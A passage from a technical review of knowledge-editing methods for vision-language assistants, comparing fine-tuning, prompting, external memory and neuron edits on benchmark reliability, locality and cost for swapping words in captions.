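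- **Fine-tuning** adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent until it gives the new answer.
- **IKE**, or in-context knowledge editing, leaves the weights alone. It puts the new fact in the prompt, along with worked examples retrieved for their similarity to it. Some examples repeat a new fact, some apply it to a reworded question, and some show an unrelated question keeping its old answer.
- **SERAC** stores the edit in an external memory. A small classifier compares each request with the memory. If they match, a separate small model answers using the stored edit, and otherwise the original model answers as usual.
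- **FiNE** learns changes to the output vectors of neurons with high direct scores.
- **DECODE** does this twice, for neurons chosen with the picture question and for neurons chosen with the text question.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, DECODE edits 40 neurons at each stage and trains for at most 200 steps. In a separate test, ten neurons per stage were enough for 95.8% of picture questions. The training also includes a penalty meant to protect unrelated knowledge, but as printed, the penalty compares the edited and original models on the question being edited, so it limits the edit itself and protects other questions only indirectly.

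These are the results for LLaVA. The first two columns give the share of answers that exactly match the new answer, and the last two compare the model's answers to unrelated questions before and after the edit.

| Method | New answer, with picture | New answer, text only | Locality, with picture | Locality, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.98 | 99.72 | 20.38 | 21.07 |
| IKE | 13.11 | 36.47 | 38.12 | 9.16 |
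| SERAC | 99.58 | 26.55 | 99.56 | 100.00 |
| FiNE | 97.01 | 92.74 | 34.11 | 27.96 |
| DECODE | 91.05 | 94.49 | 55.77 | 54.31 |

Fine-tuning is the most reliable method here, but it changes answers to unrelated questions about pictures the most. DECODE is about nine points less reliable but has much better locality. Fu and colleagues measure locality as the cosine similarity between the old and new answers, so DECODE's score of 55.77 does not mean that 56% of the answers stayed the same. The unrelated questions are also an easy test. For the wryneck, one asks who voiced a character in *Monsters, Inc.* and another asks about a picture of an award, so neither would show whether the edit renamed other birds.

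IKE's score of 13.11% on exact matches is misleadingly low. It scores 73.78% under a looser rule, which appears to accept the new answer inside a longer response. The looser rule is fairer for captions, since a caption is a whole sentence. But the two sets of scores are sometimes inconsistent. Any exact match should also pass the looser rule, yet FiNE scores 97.01% on exact matches and only 94.88% on the looser rule. For DECODE in Qwen-VL, one such gap is ten points. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

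Fu and colleagues rank the methods by an average of six scores, three with pictures and three without. DECODE comes first with 78.5, and fine-tuning, SERAC and FiNE follow at about 73. Only the three picture scores (reliability, generality and locality) matter to someone who just wants to change captions. SERAC averages 99.6 on these and DECODE 78.5, although SERAC fails on text questions.

DECODE did better in Qwen-VL, with 97.6% reliability and a locality of 93.9 on picture questions, compared with 7.0 for fine-tuning. So a neuron edit can be reliable and fairly contained, but how well it works depends heavily on the model.

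### Why an edit made with a picture can fail in text

DECODE uses two stages to address a problem with FiNE. In InstructBLIP, FiNE gave the new answer to 86.46% of picture questions but only 68.33% of text questions. Fu and colleagues call this editing decoupling failure and attribute it to the neurons involved. They ranked neurons by direct score for each kind of question and compared the two top-50 lists, using a score that equals 1 when the lists are identical.

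| Assistant | Overlap of picture and text neurons | FiNE, with picture | FiNE, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.018 | 86.46% | 68.33% |
| Qwen-VL | 0.355 | 92.28% | 79.84% |
| LLaVA | 0.565 | 97.01% | 92.74% |

FiNE loses more in text when the two lists overlap less. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if editing the picture neurons misses the text neurons. Fu and colleagues go further and conclude that assistants in general keep knowledge in separate pathways for each kind of input. They also call LLaVA's overlap "remarkably low", which is hard to reconcile with a value of 0.565.

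The overlap in InstructBLIP may also be low because the model fails to recognise what is pictured and so never retrieves the fact. In one example, the question is which country the Angora rabbit comes from. With text alone, the top neuron promotes "England", "Australia" and "Germany". With the picture, the top neuron promotes "hole", "golf" and "course". That neuron doesn't look like a second store for the same fact, so InstructBLIP may not have recognised the rabbit.

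Such failures are common even in newer models. Nikandrou and colleagues tested whether assistants knew about regional foods, instruments and customs. Qwen3-VL-8B could describe 67.7% of them from the name alone, but scored only 34.9 out of 100 at identifying them in pictures.

One of DECODE's results also counts against separate pathways. After an edit to only the picture neurons, InstructBLIP gave the new answer to 86.7% of text questions, slightly more than the 84.0% for picture questions. LLaVA's lists of picture and text neurons overlap far more, but after the same kind of edit it gave the new answer to only 63.9% of text questions. The InstructBLIP figures may be a copying error, because all six scores in that row are within 0.25 points of those for edits to both sets. If they are right, an edit to the picture neurons can carry over to text even when the two sets overlap little.

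Fine-tuning hardly had this problem. In InstructBLIP, its score fell only from 99.4% on questions with a picture to 98.2% on text-only questions. Its changes were broad enough to affect both kinds of question, which is probably also why it damaged so many unrelated answers.

DECODE still depends on finding suitable neurons. In one case, the edit failed to teach the model that the common yellowthroat, a bird, is a "New World warbler", and the edited model answered both questions with "I." The top text neuron promoted "war", "War" and "Ward", so it was a neuron for the beginning of the word "warbler" and had nothing to do with birds. LLaVA's "to" neuron for "toy" had the same weakness.

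### Replacing whole captions

The older comparison for captions is MMEdit, the benchmark on which Cheng and colleagues introduced their three criteria for multimodal models. In one of its two parts, the edit should replace the whole of a caption that BLIP-2 got wrong. The table gives the share of captions that exactly matched the target, along with locality on other pictures, measured here as the share of answers that stayed the same. MEND computes its weight changes with a small trained network.

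| Method | BLIP-2, exact caption | BLIP-2, locality | MiniGPT-4, exact caption | MiniGPT-4, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 16.6% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| IKE | 93.8% | 3.0% | 77.0% | 4.7% |
| SERAC | 98.9% | 7.5% | 97.3% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 80.0% | 70.8% | 80.8% | 75.3% |

Prompting easily beats fine-tuning here, the reverse of DECODE's exact-match results. The models may have had too little fine-tuning to reproduce a whole sentence, since MiniGPT-4 got 65.4% of word pieces right but no complete caption. The unedited model already got 31.3% of word pieces right, so fine-tuning added only 34.1 percentage points.

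IKE was tested on an easier task than swapping a word. The prompt already contains the complete target caption, so the model only has to copy it. To change "cat" to "monkey" in every description, the model would have to write a new caption for each picture and alter one word. MMEdit's generality test doesn't measure this either, because it uses a generated picture that fits the original caption, and the expected output is the same sentence. A good word swap should produce different sentences for different pictures.

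The most striking difference from DECODE's results is SERAC's locality, which is 7% here and 99.6% in DECODE. The original SERAC was made for text, and Cheng and colleagues note that nothing in its training limits its effect on pictures. This is especially risky for captions because almost every caption request contains the same few words. A classifier that uses only the text cannot distinguish a cat from a bus, so a memory for captions has to compare the pictures as well.

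### Harder questions and newer models

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MMKE-Bench*, built the benchmark from which DECODE's questions come. The original version is harder. Each edit is a picture with a free-form description, such as a changed account of what a referee's gesture means, and the test question asks about one detail. In LLaVA-1.5, averaged over three kinds of edit, the results were much lower than in DECODE's version:

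| Method | Correct word pieces, with picture | Locality, with picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 48.5% | 18.0% |
| IKE | 61.5% | 18.6% |
| SERAC | 33.8% | 99.7% |

Fine-tuning probably did so much better in DECODE's test because the model trained directly on the question and answer, while here it has to learn from a description and then pick out the relevant part.

SERAC's high locality is less impressive than it seems, because SERAC apparently left LLaVA's answers almost unchanged, and a method that changes nothing has perfect locality. SERAC scored 35.7% on text questions, the same as when Du and colleagues fine-tuned only the projector. Fine-tuning the projector cannot change answers to text questions, so 35.7% must be the unedited model's score.

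The tests by Nikandrou and colleagues are more useful for a name swap, since each edit corrects what a model calls something in a picture. They also use newer models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. For Qwen3-VL-8B, with 864 edits made one at a time, the results were:

| Method | Same picture | Another picture of the same thing | Locality, with picture | Locality, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 100.0% | 70.3% | 84.4% | 79.8% |
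| Fine-tuning, projector | 98.7% | 22.6% | 78.2% | 93.6% |
| IKE | 96.8% | 96.4% | 29.9% | 31.6% |
| MEND | 93.1% | 85.9% | 80.8% | 89.6% |

With a new photograph, IKE produced the right name far more often than fine-tuning did, but it also changed most unrelated answers. The other models showed the same trade-off. Fine-tuning's locality of 84.4% suggests that its very low locality in DECODE's test is avoidable, although the two tests used different models and measured locality differently. Nikandrou and colleagues also chose unrelated questions that resembled the edited ones, which should have made their test harder. A fair test of neuron edits would need a fine-tuning baseline at least as careful as theirs.

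Fine-tuning the projector taught the model to name one photograph and little else. That supports Pan's choice to edit the language model. Cheng and colleagues had similarly found that MEND reached 99.4% reliability when editing BLIP-2's language model but only 65.2% when editing its vision module.

None of the methods gave the models a fuller understanding of the things they had learned to name. Nikandrou and colleagues asked follow-up questions, such as where people play "this wind instrument" at weddings, which require the model to recognise the instrument and recall a fact about it. No method scored above 28.1% on these questions, and most answers in a sample had not changed. A model made to call a cat something else might likewise still treat it as a cat when answering any question other than what it is called.

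### Using the prompt only when it applies

IKE disturbs unrelated answers largely because it adds its examples to every prompt, whatever the question. An operator can avoid this by checking first whether the edit is relevant. VICE, the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, works this way:

1. It stores each edit with worked examples and a short description of the picture, written by the assistant itself.
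2. For each new request, it uses CLIP and a small trained network to compare the picture and question with the stored ones.
3. If the best match is close enough, it adds that edit to the prompt. Otherwise the assistant gets the request unchanged.

On MMEdit's captions, VICE reached 98.9% reliability in LLaVA-1.5, compared with 82.2% for LiveEdit, which keeps each edit in a separate module. Both had perfect locality. On new pictures, VICE scored 79.6% and LiveEdit 78.3%. After 1,000 stored edits, VICE's score on new pictures fell to about 61%, probably because it missed or confused some of the stored captions.

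The threshold for a match controls the trade-off between generality and locality. On visual questions, a low threshold gave 98.4% generality with new pictures but only 75.0% locality, while a very high one reduced generality to 65.3%. Wang and colleagues trained the matching network on examples arranged like those in the test, so real requests could be harder to sort.

Another reason they preferred prompts is that weight changes can tie an edit to a photograph's background. They took photographs of birds that a model had misclassified as living on land or water, corrected 500 of these mistakes one after another, and tested the model on other photographs of the same species.

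| Habitat and background | Fine-tuning | LiveEdit | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird, water behind it | 60.9% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| Water bird, land behind it | 80.6% | 84.9% | 94.6% |
| Land bird, water behind it | 98.5% | 67.7% | 96.2% |
| Land bird, land behind it | 94.3% | 96.2% | 93.7% |

The fine-tuned model did worst on water birds photographed on water, which should be the easiest case. This is likely because the original model called too many birds on water "water birds". The corrections would then mostly have paired water backgrounds with the answer "land", and the model may have learned that pairing during fine-tuning.

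An edit that makes the model describe one cat in a tree as a monkey could similarly make it say "monkey" for other animals in trees. Neuron edits can also have this problem, because a neuron with a high score for "cat" in one photograph may partly respond to the branches. Pan's two photographs of birds by water can't rule this out.

### A plain instruction

None of these experiments compares a caption swap with a plain instruction such as "call the cat a monkey". The nearest result is from VICE, where Wang and colleagues removed the worked examples and left only the picture's description and the new fact. Reliability on visual questions in LLaVA-1.5 then fell from 100% to 32%. With the examples but no description, it was 75%. Stating a fact was not enough for this model, but an explicit instruction might have worked better, because the prompt only said "New Fact" and gave a question and its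 answer, without telling the model what to do with it.

LLaVA-1.5 is also an old model, as are InstructBLIP and the first Qwen-VL, all from 2023. Du and colleagues found that IKE's score with pictures rose from 38.3% in BLIP-2 to 54.5% in MiniGPT-4 and 61.5% in LLaVA-1.5. They attribute LLaVA's lead partly to better instruction following. On the naming test by Nikandrou and colleagues, IKE scored between 96.8% and 99.7% in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. The two tests are too different to compare their scores directly, but together they suggest that IKE works better in newer models. The leading assistants of 2026 follow instructions much better than LLaVA-1.5, so the old results probably understate what a plain instruction can do today.

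An instruction can also express things that Pan's edit can't. It can name a fire hydrant or a company, however many word pieces the name has. It can apply to just one photograph, or to all cats except kittens. Because the model receives the instruction before it starts writing, it can produce a verb and an article that suit the new noun, whereas the neuron edit produced "a white food sleeping in a tree".

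Prompting also has drawbacks. An instruction that bans an offensive word usually has to contain the word. A capable assistant may add that the animal is really a cat, which would be good behaviour in most settings but would defeat the purpose here. IKE's poor locality suggests that extra text in the prompt can affect unrelated answers, though one sentence should affect them much less than a long list of examples.

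For a simple noun, it takes even less work to search the finished caption for "cat" and replace it with "monkey". Doing this to LLaVA's caption of the white cat gives "a white monkey sleeping in a tree", exactly what Pan's edit produced. The replacement changes nothing else in the sentence and can't affect a caption without the word. It would miss "kitten" and fail where the grammar has to change, but many of the printed neuron edits failed too. Any claim that neuron editing is useful for removing words from captions should be tested against this baseline.

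### Cost, access and control

The methods also differ in what they require from the person making the edit.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Extra work per request | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | The prompt | None | One more sentence to read | Delete the sentence |
| IKE | The prompt | A collection of worked examples | A much longer prompt | Delete the examples |
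| SERAC | Control over which model gets each request | Training a classifier and a small model | A check, and sometimes a different model | Delete the stored edit |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a provider's training service | Training for each edit | None | Restore the old weights |
| Neuron edit | The weights and activations | A short calculation or brief training for each edit | None | Subtract the stored change |

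Pan's edit takes the least computation of the methods that change the weights, because it doesn't run the model after finding the neurons. FiNE and DECODE need gradients through the whole model, which makes them closer to fine-tuning, although they change far fewer weights. A prompt takes almost no effort to write but adds computation to every request. A 20-token instruction, for example, adds 20 million tokens over a million captions. Prompting therefore takes less computation for a handful of pictures, but editing the weights could be worthwhile for a service that captions millions, if the edit were reliable enough.

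Neuron editing is an option mainly for developers and for people who use models with downloadable weights. Many of the strongest assistants are available only through their developers' services, which don't let customers read activations or change individual neurons. Fu and colleagues list this lack of access as a limitation of DECODE, and the alternatives they suggest for such models include retrieval and external memory.

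**Permanence.** An edit to the weights stays with the model wherever it is deployed. *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026) argues that such edits are more persistent and robust than external ones because they don't require lookups while the model runs. But further training may undo them. Permanence also helps little if the edit covers only one word piece and users can still get the same idea in another language.

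**Reversibility.** Anyone who kept the right records can undo a neuron edit, a prompt change or fine-tuning. For Pan's edit of five neurons in LLaVA, the record is five vectors of 5,120 numbers each, or 25,600 in total. Subtracting them restores the old output vectors, apart from rounding errors, and leaves other edits in place. Undoing one round of fine-tuning while keeping later ones is harder, because each round starts from weights that earlier rounds changed.

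An edit inside the model is also harder for others to notice than a line in a prompt. Fu and colleagues warn that anyone could use knowledge editing to insert misinformation into a model, and recommend access controls, logs of all edits and monitoring afterwards. Without such a log, someone who downloads an edited assistant has no simple way to learn that it calls cats monkeys before seeing it make that mistake.

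Operators may want an edit to hold even when a user argues against it, but the benchmarks described here don't measure this. If the operator uses a prompt instead, the result depends on whose instructions the model prioritizes. Developers now commonly train assistants to prioritize an operator's instructions over a user's, but the training isn't perfect.

A user can still overcome an edit to the weights, even though the edit doesn't compete with the user's words in this way. In the earlier example, "cat" led "monkey" by 3 logits and the edit shifted the balance by 5, leaving "monkey" ahead by 2. If the user writes "the animal is a cat, please describe it", attention can carry the word "cat" from the question to the caption. If that raises "cat" by more than 2 logits relative to "monkey", the model will write "cat" again. A stronger edit would be harder to overcome, but it would also be more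 likely to make the model repeat the new word or put it where it doesn't belong.
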